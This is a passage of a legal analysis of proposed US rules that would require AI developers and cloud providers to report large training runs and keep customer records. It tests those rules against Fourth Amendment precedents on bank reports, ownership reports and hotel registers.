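# Mandatory AI compute reports and cloud providers' customer records: what limits US government access

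## Two ways to inform the government about large AI training runs

Developers of large AI models measure training in compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The biggest models have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Training at that scale requires a data center and is very expensive, so compute is one of the few things about AI development that outsiders can count. Since 2023, US officials have tried to use compute to find out who is building the most powerful models.

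The government could learn about large AI training runs in two ways. In the first, a company must send the government a report once a training run passes a set size. In the second, cloud companies must keep records on their customers, which officials can request later. Both can give officials access to private information, so both raise questions under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government searches, and under federal statutes that protect stored data. No court has ruled on a compute-reporting rule, so lawyers have to argue by analogy, mostly to cases about bank records and phone data.

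### What gets written down, and who holds it

The three parties involved are the government, the compute provider (a company, usually a cloud company, that rents out processing power) and the provider's customer, which may be an AI developer or another business, such as an online shop.

Under the first design, the law sets a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, and a company that crosses it must file a threshold report. The report describes a particular training run or cluster of machines. An official reads it when it arrives, without needing to suspect anyone of wrongdoing, and the agency keeps its own copy. Usually the developer reports on itself, but a law can instead require the cloud provider to report on a customer, who did not help write the report and may not know it exists.

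Standing customer records are identity, payment and usage files that a provider keeps on all its customers, whether or not anyone asks for them. A rule that requires such files is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a term from banking for rules that make a business verify who its customers are and keep the evidence. The provider holds the files, and an official sees one only after demanding it, perhaps years later. Officials will never open most of them. The information is about the customer, although much of it was originally the provider's own billing data.

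Mandatory reports give the government a lot of information about very few companies, while cloud providers' customer records give it potential access to limited information about many more. It isn't clear which should worry a customer more.

Sometimes the developer and the cloud provider are the same company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with the largest cloud companies. A developer that trains on its own machines has no outside provider keeping records on it, so a customer-records rule doesn't cover it unless the rule expressly addresses internal use. A requirement that developers report their own training runs doesn't have this gap.

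### The Fourth Amendment and the ladder of legal process

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" and specifies what a warrant must contain. Courts first decide whether the government conducted a search and, if it did, whether the search was reasonable.

Under the Fourth Amendment, officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to find something out, or when they invade a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning one that the person holds and society accepts. Reading a document about someone is therefore not necessarily a search of that person. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no protected expectation of privacy in the bank's records of his account. Under this rule, called the third-party doctrine, a person generally keeps no Fourth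 Amendment claim to information voluntarily given to someone else, which is why it matters so much who holds the record.

A search often requires a warrant to be reasonable. A judge or magistrate must approve the warrant in advance, based on sworn evidence amounting to probable cause, and it must specify the place to search and the things to seize. The framers had in mind the general warrants that British officers used in the American colonies, which Ali F. Ansari describes in *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, published in The Regulatory Review. Those warrants identified no specific subject and so could reach anybody. Courts do not always require a warrant, though. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring banks to report certain transactions to the Treasury without a warrant.

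The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a cloud company that logs its customers' hours to bill them is not conducting a search under the amendment. That conclusion is harder to defend when a statute requires the logging.

Officials can seek information from a company in several ways, which lawyers often picture as a ladder. On the lowest rung, an official simply asks, and the company can say no. The next rung is a subpoena, which is a formal demand. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena itself, without first going to a judge. If the company refuses, the agency has to go to court, where a judge will normally enforce the demand if the agency has authority over the subject, the records are relevant to its inquiry and the demand is not too vague or burdensome. The next rung is a court order, which a judge must approve beforehand, but on a factual showing weaker than probable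 cause. The top rung is a warrant, which requires probable cause. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute on data held by online services, assigns different kinds of customer data to different rungs.

These legal standards don't apply to a threshold report, because no official picks a target and no judge reviews the choice. Congress or an agency sets the rule in advance for a whole class of companies, and each company's own activity triggers its duty to report. With standing customer records, the government's access depends almost entirely on which legal standard an official must meet before opening a file.

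### Why researchers wanted cloud providers to keep records

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes the case for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced chips. Export controls stopped a Chinese military laboratory from buying the chips but not from renting time on them. Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on foreign access because a provider can see how much computing each customer uses and cut it off, whereas control over a chip is lost once it leaves the country.

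Their "know your customer" scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which at the time would have covered a handful of models. Above it, the provider would record the customer's directors, its beneficial owners (the people who really own or control it), those owners' dates of birth, home addresses and government ID numbers, and a general description of what the computing was for. It would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as a company on a US export blacklist. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations, so Egan and Heim argued that nobody would need to look at a customer's code or data.

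A developer could avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training project into smaller runs that each fall below it, or by dividing the project across several providers. Some bank customers have split their money into smaller sums in the same way, because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000.

Heim and colleagues also noted that oversight of frontier AI often relies on what companies report about themselves, and that a company may have an incentive to distort the results. If the provider keeps its own record of the computing it sold, officials can check the developer's report against it. The record can also help trace who was responsible after an incident. Heim and colleagues treat record keeping and reporting as distinct functions, and they would extend the records to American customers whose use reaches the frontier threshold. On this view the two designs complement each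 other, and a government that wanted reliable information would probably want both. That makes the legal question more pressing, because a combined scheme carries the legal risks of each design.

### The federal reporting rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the first US attempt at a threshold report. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing very capable "dual-use foundation models" and from anyone acquiring a large computing cluster. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definitions, the threshold for a model was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for one trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President gather information about industries important to national defense. The act is broad enough for either design because it authorizes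 the President to demand reports, require record-keeping, and inspect books and premises.

Commerce began with a one-off mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). A training run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered the reporting duty. So would acquiring or building a cluster with internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that peak would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. It would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below their peak.

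The report had two stages. Each quarter a company would email the department to say whether it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- training activities, and how the company protected them from physical and cyber attack
- who owned and possessed the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company secured them
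- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous
- other information about safety, reliability or national security risks.

The last item is very broad, and the draft added that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. The size of a training run alone would have triggered the duty to report, but officials would have decided case by case how much the company had to disclose. A short notice that a run has crossed 10^26 operations is easy to defend as a modest regulatory report, but an open-ended questionnaire about security and test results is a bigger demand, so any assessment of the design has to cover both stages.

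Commerce estimated that the reporting requirement would have covered at most 15 companies, and possibly none, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected that number to grow as the technology advanced. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if all 15 had filed. A company that had reported once and then fallen below the thresholds would have had to confirm that it was below them for seven more quarters. Commerce would have treated the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bars publication or disclosure unless the President finds that withholding the information would harm national defense.

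### The cloud customer rule

The KYC effort is older, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces it to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021. Prompted by concern about hacking, that order required the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders. Executive Order 14110 extended the duty to foreign resellers of US cloud services and added reports on AI training.

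Commerce combined the two orders in a proposed rule of January 29, 2024, published at 89 Fed. Reg. 5698. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) covered providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect:

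- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment, including card or account numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses
- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

Unlike a name or card number, which is collected once, the log of every access, with times and network addresses, keeps growing and can show when and roughly where somebody works. Providers would have kept all these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce said one purpose was to "facilitate law enforcement requests for such records".

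The draft set no size threshold for these requirements. Providers would have had to keep a file on a foreign student using a free trial just as they would on a foreign AI laboratory, which is very different from what Egan and Heim had in mind. The rule formally excluded Americans, but a provider can't know that a customer is American without asking, so the draft required providers to obtain identifying information from every potential customer. An account would have been exempt from the remaining duties only once the provider had verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, US-organized entities and anyone located in the country.

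The same proposal would also have required a threshold report. A provider that knew of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a sufficiently large model would have had 15 days to tell Commerce. The report would have repeated the identity, payment and IP data from the customer file and added the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's security practices and recent breaches. Commerce left the exact technical threshold to later interpretive rules. A customer file normally stays with the provider until an official makes a specific demand, and the report would have removed this main protection for customers training large models.

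Providers could avoid the identification program only through an exemption from Commerce, which was available to companies that ran an approved program for deterring abuse of their services. In deciding whether to grant one, Commerce would weigh the company's voluntary cooperation with law enforcement. The exemption did not cover the training-run reports.

### What is in force in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Neither proposal seems to have become law. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the quarterly reporting rule as not finalized in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024) and the cloud customer rule as still a proposal in March 2025. No final version of either has appeared since.

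The revocation of Executive Order 14110 affected the two methods differently. A 2025 presidential notice on GovInfo, the government's document site, records the revocation but still lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures against foreign hacking. The customer-identification half of the cloud rule therefore kept its legal basis, and Commerce could in principle return to it. The quarterly report lost the order that called for it, though a later administration might still revive it under the Defense Production Act alone, as long as Congress keeps that act in force.

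The federal government has adopted an export control. For years the Commerce Department held that renting out computing power was not an export, a position that the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to a 2009 advisory opinion. An interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that position. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies whose ultimate parent is there. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's rating of chip power. About 760 Nvidia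 H100s, a common AI chip rated at roughly 15,800 units each, reach that threshold.

The license duty differs from both designs. It depends on computing capacity and on where a customer's parent company is located, and nobody has to report a training run as such. But a data center operator can't tell whether the duty applies without knowing who its customers are and who owns them, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to review their customer due diligence. Providers will therefore probably build up files much like the ones Commerce proposed in 2024, with no KYC rule setting what the files must contain or how long providers must keep them.

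In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

The states have gone further with thresholds. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the largest of them must also send it summaries of certain risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar pattern and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover developers based on the compute they use for training, and most of the required reporting concerns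 what happens afterwards. Neither law requires cloud companies to keep records on their customers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required this for customers buying enough computing to train a very large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state laws may not last in their present form, because in March 2026 the Trump administration published a legislative framework that urges Congress to override state AI laws.

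## Testing whether a mandatory report is reasonable

A company that objects to a compulsory report will rarely win by arguing that officials needed a warrant. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring corporations to file tax returns, and since then disputes have usually been about whether a particular report goes too far. The closest precedent for a compute report is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, in which banks and their customers challenged a duty to report large cash transactions. In the same case, the Court used separate reasoning to uphold a duty on banks to keep records.

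### The $10,000 cash report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 after hearings about people who used banks to hide crimes and evade taxes. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it, the act let the Secretary of the Treasury require reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations". That standard could have covered almost any payment, but the act imposed no duties until the Treasury wrote regulations.

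The regulations were much narrower. Anyone taking or sending more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the US border had to report it, and US residents had to declare foreign bank accounts on their tax returns. Inside the country, only banks and other financial institutions had to report, and only transactions of more than $10,000 in currency. They could leave out an established customer, such as a supermarket, whose deposits were normal for its line of business, but the Treasury could demand a list of those customers' names.

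On the domestic form the bank entered:

- the name, address, occupation and Social Security number of the person making the transaction
- similar details for anyone that person was acting for
- the type and amount of the transaction, the denominations of the notes and a description of any check involved
- the kind of identification the person showed
- the bank's own identity.

Several bank customers, a bank, the bankers' association and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 1972. The trial court struck down the domestic reporting requirements because the act would have allowed the Treasury to demand the details of almost every transaction, including personal checks. The Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision, six to three. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that judges had to assess the reports the Treasury actually required, not those it might have required, because the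 act punished only people who broke the regulations.

After that the banks lost easily. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions and earns money from them, so it is not an outsider forced to help the government. A bank already had much of the information or would have collected it anyway. The form also made banks ask customers for some details "simply because the Government wants it". The majority accepted this because the details were few and clearly described, the transactions were "abnormally large", and Congress had a tenable reason to think people misused such transactions.

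The border reports were even easier to uphold. Rehnquist pointed to sixty years of income tax returns and to the government's long-standing power to examine travelers' belongings. The challengers compared the reports to a general warrant, citing a case in which Texas police had a warrant for any books and papers about the Communist Party. Rehnquist answered that the Treasury wanted limited facts about a limited group of transactions, and that "the information sought is about commerce, not literature".

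The Court never decided whether the domestic reports violated the rights of bank customers. None of the customers who sued had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000, so none could show that a bank would report them. They therefore lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, and the banks could not assert the customers' rights for them. The Court was careful not to suggest that a customer with standing would win. It also left open whether the Constitution requires anyone to tell the customer about the report.

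In a compute case, a court probably couldn't avoid these questions. Few bank customers can prove that they will deposit $10,000 in cash, but a developer that rents enough chips for a 10^26 run knows that it exceeds the reporting threshold. If the law made its cloud provider report the run, the developer could challenge that report as a violation of its own rights. *Miller* would help the government because it held that customers have no protected interest in their bank's records, but the 1974 decision on reports wouldn't settle the matter.

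Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed with the result but wrote that a "significant extension" of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. He also thought the potential for abuse was greater because officials got the information without going to a judge. Without these two justices, Rehnquist's opinion would have had only four votes, one short of a majority, so a lawyer attacking a broader report will certainly quote Powell.

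The three dissenters would have struck down the reporting requirements. Justice William O. Douglas argued that a bank account reflects its owner's debts, family and civic commitments, and objected that other agencies could get the reports on written request, without notice to the customer. He asked whether the Court would accept a law that made telephone companies record every call and give the recordings to any federal agency on request. Justice William Brennan objected mainly that the statute let the Secretary demand whatever reports he believed would be useful. Brennan thought a modest first set of regulations did not cure that. Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent concentrated on the record-keeping rules.

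Brennan's objection is the most relevant to AI, because Commerce's 2024 proposal would have let officials decide what each developer had to answer. But the Supreme Court rejected it in 1974, and courts still examine what an agency has required, not everything its statute might allow.

### The three-part test

Rehnquist took his test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered twenty salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and an appeals court had backed the order. The companies filed reports to show that they had complied. More than four years later, in September 1947, the Commission demanded much more detailed reports within 30 days. Each producer had to state its prices and terms of sale since January 1944 and send price lists and the freight rates it used. Two companies refused, and the government sued them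 for penalties of $100 a day.

The Commission had no evidence that anyone had broken the order. The companies called the demand a fishing expedition, and Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, was willing to assume that it was. Jackson thought this didn't matter. Courts need a live dispute before they can demand evidence, but an agency is more like a grand jury, which can investigate on a mere suspicion or because it wants to be sure that nobody is breaking the law. Even "official curiosity" could support a request to a corporation. The demand was lawful if it met three conditions:

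- the agency had authority to make the inquiry
- the demand was not too indefinite
- the information was reasonably relevant.

This test is easy for an agency to pass, and Jackson made it easier by observing that corporations cannot claim the same privacy as individuals. But an inquiry can be so sweeping, and so unrelated to the matter under investigation, that it exceeds the agency's power. One of the salt companies had warned that if the Commission won, it could make car manufacturers file reports that included actual cars. Jackson replied that the limits on what counts as a report would stop the Commission well short of that.

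Jackson would not consider whether the demand was too burdensome in practice because neither company had asked the Commission to narrow or clarify it. They had only denied its power to make the demand. If an AI developer ignores an overbroad set of questions, a court may likewise refuse to consider the burden, so the developer should object to the agency first and keep a record of what compliance would cost.

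*Morton Salt* concerned an order to particular companies already under a court decree, while the cash report applied to every bank in the country. The Court used the same three conditions in both cases, so they can apply to a general duty to report training runs and to the questions an official later sends to one developer.

### Two courts disagree about ownership reports

The biggest recent dispute over mandatory reports concerned the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed as part of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The act targeted shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who is behind a payment. Most small corporations and limited liability companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, who their beneficial owners were. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25 percent of the company or had "substantial control" over it.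 The company had to report each owner's full name, date of birth, address and government ID, and update the report when anything changed.

Judge Brasher (2025) upheld the act in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, writing for a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in general and not just in one party's case. To win, they had to show that the act would be valid in no circumstances, or that it lacked a "plainly legitimate sweep", which is very hard to do. A company with unusually sensitive facts could still bring a narrower challenge.

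The Fourth Amendment part of the opinion runs to about three pages and takes most of its reasoning from the bank case. The act applied the same duty to every company that met its definition, so there was "nothing arbitrary or discretionary" about who had to report. The act required no more detail than the 1970s cash form. Brasher also listed its privacy safeguards. Only certain kinds of agency could obtain the reports, and only on request and in certain circumstances. The Treasury had to guard against breaches, and the Comptroller General had to audit how it used the data. The opinion had already found the act valid under the bank case before mentioning these safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much they counted, but a drafter would be unwise to leave them out.

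Nine months earlier, in *Small Business Association of Michigan v. Yellen* (March 2025), a federal trial court had held that requiring the same reports was an unreasonable search. The legal blog post *W.D.Mich.: Corporate Transparency Act reporting requirements are an unreasonable search* (2025) reproduces the court's reasoning at length.

The Michigan court first explained why the report was a search, which Brasher didn't discuss. It relied on both property and privacy. To work out who had "substantial control", a company had to consult private agreements among its owners, which are among the "papers" that the amendment names. Most or all states had never required companies to disclose their beneficial owners, so the owners had good reason to expect privacy. The Treasury also planned to put the answers in a central database that officials could search in seconds, which the court compared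 to the phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

The court then compared the ownership report with the bank's cash report and found it worse on almost every point. The cash report had a clear $10,000 threshold and covered only a fraction of transactions, while the ownership report required a judgment about "substantial control" and covered nearly every small company. The Treasury expected about 32.6 million existing companies to report. The act exempted many of the largest and best-known businesses, and complying would cost the smallest an estimated $22 billion in the first year. Banks had been under close federal supervision for decades, unlike a family-owned property company. A bank also reported on transactions it had taken part in, but these companies had to report directly on their own owners. Finally, the ownership report was plainly meant for criminal investigation,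 and the court thought law enforcement had other tools.

The argument about selection is much stronger than the ones about criminal investigation and the $22 billion. The 1974 majority had already decided that a criminal-investigation purpose does not make a reporting law generally suspect, and the $22 billion averages about $675 for each of 32.6 million companies. The Court in the bank case did, however, rely on the fact that the reports singled out unusually large transactions, and the Corporate Transparency Act was barely selective. Brasher thought a duty that treated companies alike protected them from official whim, while the Michigan court thought the same breadth meant the government was collecting everything in case it later proved useful.

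Brasher's opinion has more authority because it binds federal trial courts in three states, while a Michigan trial court's ruling binds no other court. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the disagreement. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *National Small Business United v. Scott Bessent* (2026) shows that the losing side petitioned in April, West Virginia and 24 other states filed a brief, and the government opposed review in August. A second group asked the justices to take its case before the Fifth Circuit had ruled. Grossman, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment*, called the act a "first-of-its-kind" federal mandate covering more than 30 million domestic companies.

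The Court turned down both petitions on October 5, 2026, as MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reported. A denial means that fewer than four of the nine justices voted to hear the case, and it is not a ruling on the merits. The justices normally give no reasons. The Eleventh Circuit's judgment stands, but lower courts don't have to treat the denial as approval of the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning.

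The justices also had a practical reason to wait. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting US companies, so most of the businesses that had complained no longer had to file. According to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*, the states replied that a new administration, or a court ruling against the interim rule, could bring the full duty back. If that happens, the justices may well see the question again.

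### Real estate, cryptocurrency and $200 cash reports

FinCEN's residential real-estate rule also requires title companies and other professionals to report certain sales in which a company or trust buys a home without an ordinary mortgage. In *Fidelity National Financial v. Bessent* (February 2026), a federal trial court in Florida rejected a Fourth Amendment challenge to the rule. The title insurer argued that the government was demanding reports on a broad class of sales with no evidence of wrongdoing in any of them. The court answered that the bank regulations had done the same. It added that the statute behind the rule already required the information to be relevant to possible violations of law, which is a stricter condition than the Fourth Amendment imposes. Because the court had found that the rule met the statute, it concluded that the constitutional challenge failed too.

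Cryptocurrency reports raise a different problem, because one short entry can open up a great deal of other information. A report therefore shouldn't be judged only by its length. Businesses already had to report receiving more than $10,000 in cash, and in 2021 Congress extended that duty to digital assets. The report identifies the person who paid. The challengers in *Carman v. Yellen* pointed out that many cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of every payment, so an official who can match a name to one payment may be able to trace that person's other payments too. In August 2024 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the Fourth Amendment claim was ready for a court to hear, but it did not decide whether the reports were reasonable.

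The third example concerns the reporting threshold. In 2025 FinCEN ordered currency exchanges and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. The threshold elsewhere stayed at $10,000. The Institute for Justice (2025), whose lawyers represent businesses challenging the order, said that one client's San Diego shop had never handled a transaction above $10,000 and now faced hundreds of extra hours of paperwork a month, on almost every customer. Another client, in Laredo, Texas, changes dollars and pesos for people going shopping. These are the challengers' own descriptions, but it is hard to dispute that lowering the threshold from $10,000 to $200 extends reporting from unusual transactions to ordinary ones, which the 1974 majority's phrase "abnormally large" does not fit. An order that applies only in chosen ZIP codes also gives officials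 more discretion than a national rule does.

### How a 10^26 report compares

These cases apply to AI training only by analogy. The table compares Commerce's two unfinalized 2024 proposals with the bank and ownership reports. The developer's report has two rows because its initial notice and follow-up questions raise different problems.

| Report | Who has to file, and when | What it contains | Official discretion | Source of the duty |
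|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank cash report | Banks, for more than $10,000 in currency | Customer's identity and a short description of the transaction | Little, since there is one form | 1970 act with a finding by Congress |
| Ownership report | Most small companies, of any income | Identity of each beneficial owner | Little, though "substantial control" is vague | Act with findings by Congress |
| Developer's quarterly notice | Companies above 10^26 operations or with a very large cluster, now or within six months | Whether the company is doing or planning either | Little | Executive order and a 1950 act |
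| Developer's follow-up answers | The same companies | Security, model weights, red-team results and other risks | A lot, since officials write the questions | Executive order and a 1950 act |
| Cloud provider's report | Providers that know of a large run by a foreign customer | Customer's identity, payment and IP data, plus details of the run | Some, since Commerce left the threshold to later rules | Executive orders |

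The threshold is the best feature of the developer's report. Commerce expected it to reach no more than 15 companies, all large technology firms, compared with 32.6 million under the Corporate Transparency Act. A judge who accepted everything in the Michigan opinion could still uphold the report, because that court wanted a bright line that covered a small, unusual group and spared small businesses, and the threshold of 10^26 operations comes close to that.

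The number is less exact than it looks, because a developer has to know whether to count failed runs, later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the computing it used to generate training data. If the rule didn't say, developers could object that the demand was too indefinite. The duty to report plans is a bigger concern. A bank files its form after the customer hands over the cash, but a developer would have had to disclose a run it intended to start within six months. Companies change their plans, and those plans would be much more valuable to a rival than a description of a finished run. A drafter could avoid most of this problem by making the duty to report begin when training does.

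A fixed threshold also becomes less selective over time. The cash threshold was still $10,000 in 2025, although it took more than $75,000 that year to buy what $10,000 bought in 1972. Banks now report transactions that Congress would have thought fairly modest. Computing power gets cheaper much faster than money loses its value, and Commerce expected the number of covered companies to grow. If ordinary businesses eventually train models above 10^26 operations, the report will start to resemble the $200 border order. The legal argument for the report would be stronger if the rule required Commerce to review the threshold every year or two.

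I doubt a court would strike down a reporting requirement because size is a poor measure of danger, although developers could correctly object that some large models are harmless and some small ones might be dangerous. The information only has to be *reasonably* relevant, and officials can infer something about what a model can do from the size of its training run. In the bank case, the court allowed mandatory reports of $10,000 cash deposits even though most people who make them are not criminals.

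The initial notice would therefore pass easily, because it applies the same rule to every company, contains very little information and leaves officials almost no discretion. The follow-up questions would be harder to defend, because Commerce would have written them case by case, with a catch-all that let it go beyond the listed topics. Brasher's argument from uniformity doesn't work for questions that can differ between developers. The government would have to rely on *Morton Salt* instead and defend each set of questions as authorized, clear and relevant.

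The government could often show that a mandatory report is reasonable. Morton Salt had to produce years of prices simply because the Federal Trade Commission wanted to see them, and the topics listed in the 2024 draft rule are at least as relevant to the security of powerful models as those prices were to the Commission's inquiry. An early challenge to the whole rule would probably fail too, because courts look at the demands an agency has actually made, and there is little to examine before Commerce sends any questions. The government is more likely to lose later, if a developer has received specific questions and has evidence that some of them are excessive. For example, a demand for the model weights themselves would come close to making a company hand over its product rather than report on it. Under the 2024 draft, a developer would have had to report only who held the weights and how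 it protected them.

Commerce could reduce the risk by publishing one standard questionnaire and deleting the catch-all. It would lose some flexibility, which matters in a field that changes every few months, but it could recover part of it by amending the questionnaire through a public process. Any new question would then apply to every developer at once.

The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Powell worried about disclosing people's beliefs and associations, and a corporation's description of its own training run reveals little about either. Red-team results and security plans are commercially sensitive, but that is mostly a reason to protect them after filing. Questions about the opinions a model expresses, or the books in its training data, would weaken the comparison with a bank form, since Rehnquist had stressed that the Treasury wanted information about commerce, not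 literature.

Two parts of the Michigan opinion would still weigh against the government. The federal government has not supervised AI developers as closely as it has banks, and a developer reporting on itself discloses its own papers, not transactions it shared with a customer. I don't find either point very convincing. Salt companies weren't supervised like banks, and anyone who files a tax return reports on themselves. But another trial court could find both points persuasive, and no Supreme Court decision would prevent it from doing so.

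The cloud provider's report looks more like the bank's. The provider is a party to the rental, earns money from it and measures the customer's usage for billing. It would not normally ask about the customer's security practices or recent breaches, but the bank case allows the government to require some extra details if they are limited and clearly described. The access logs, with their times and IP addresses, are a harder case because, as with the cryptocurrency reports, one entry on the form would reveal much more than its length suggests. The report would still serve most of its stated purpose if it included the customer's identity and the size and dates of the run but left out the access logs.

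### When Congress has made no findings

The 1974 majority relied on a "tenable congressional determination" about the misuse of large cash transactions. Congress has never made a similar finding about training runs above 10^26 operations. That threshold came from an executive order based on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

An agency rule is somewhat weaker without a finding from Congress, but the cases suggest that courts can still uphold it. In the bank case, Congress made only a general judgment, and the Treasury set the $10,000 line by regulation. In *Morton Salt*, the Commission relied on a broad power to require special reports that it had never used this way before. Jackson wrote that an agency doesn't lose a power by leaving it unused, which would help the Commerce Department defend applying a Korean War statute to AI. The Florida court upheld the real-estate rule even though FinCEN,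 not Congress, had chosen which home sales to cover.

Findings don't guarantee that a reporting requirement will survive in court, either. The Corporate Transparency Act had express findings about shell companies and financial crime, and the Michigan court still struck it down. In the Eleventh Circuit, Judge Brasher discussed the findings mainly when deciding whether the Act fell within Congress's power over interstate commerce, and he remarked that Congress doesn't strictly need findings even for that.

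Without findings, the agency itself has to point to published evidence that runs above the threshold differ from runs below it in a way that matters to national defense. The evidence has to be recent, because results from 2023 models reveal little about 2026 models. The agency also has to show that the statute covers each question. A question about how a developer protects its weights from foreign theft fits a defense statute well, but one about whether a chatbot favors a political party does not. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Commerce couldn't count on a court accepting its reading.

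Congress would resolve most of these difficulties by writing the threshold and a list of questions into a statute. California's legislature has already put a threshold of 10^26 operations into SB 53. The Fourth Amendment applies to the states too, so a challenge to that law might let a court decide for the first time whether the comparison with banks holds.

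## Giving the provider a chance to object first

A cloud provider can resist a demand for its customer files even when its customers have no constitutional objection of their own. In *Miller*, the customer lost because the records belonged to his bank. That reasoning leaves the bank with its own Fourth Amendment interest in the records, because the amendment covers "papers" and courts have long read that word to include business records.

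The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, explained why in a dispute about hotel guest registers. It said a register is the hotel's property, so the hotel can stop other people from reading it. In January 2019, a federal trial judge in Manhattan applied the same reasoning to home-rental websites in *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y* (Engelmayer, 2019). The judge gave two reasons such a company would want to keep customer data private: competitors could exploit it, and customers are more likely to stay with a company that protects their information. Both reasons apply to cloud companies. A list of a provider's biggest customers, with the number of chips each one rents, would be very useful to a rival, and an AI developer might avoid a provider that handed over customers' details without objecting.

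New York City had argued that the websites gave up any privacy claim by warning users that they might disclose data to the authorities. Engelmayer answered that such a warning may weaken the users' claim but not the company's. According to Data Protection Report (2019), almost every posted privacy policy contains a similar warning, so a cloud provider would need to rely on the same distinction.

### The Los Angeles hotel registers

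Los Angeles has required hotels to keep guest registers for over a century. Stanford law professor Weisberg (2015), in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, noted that the ordinance covered about 2,000 hotels, from the Four Seasons to places that rent rooms by the hour. Hotels had to record each guest's name and address, arrival and departure dates, room, price, method of payment and car. They had to keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. Officers needed no warrant or reason, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides City of Los Angeles v. Patel*.

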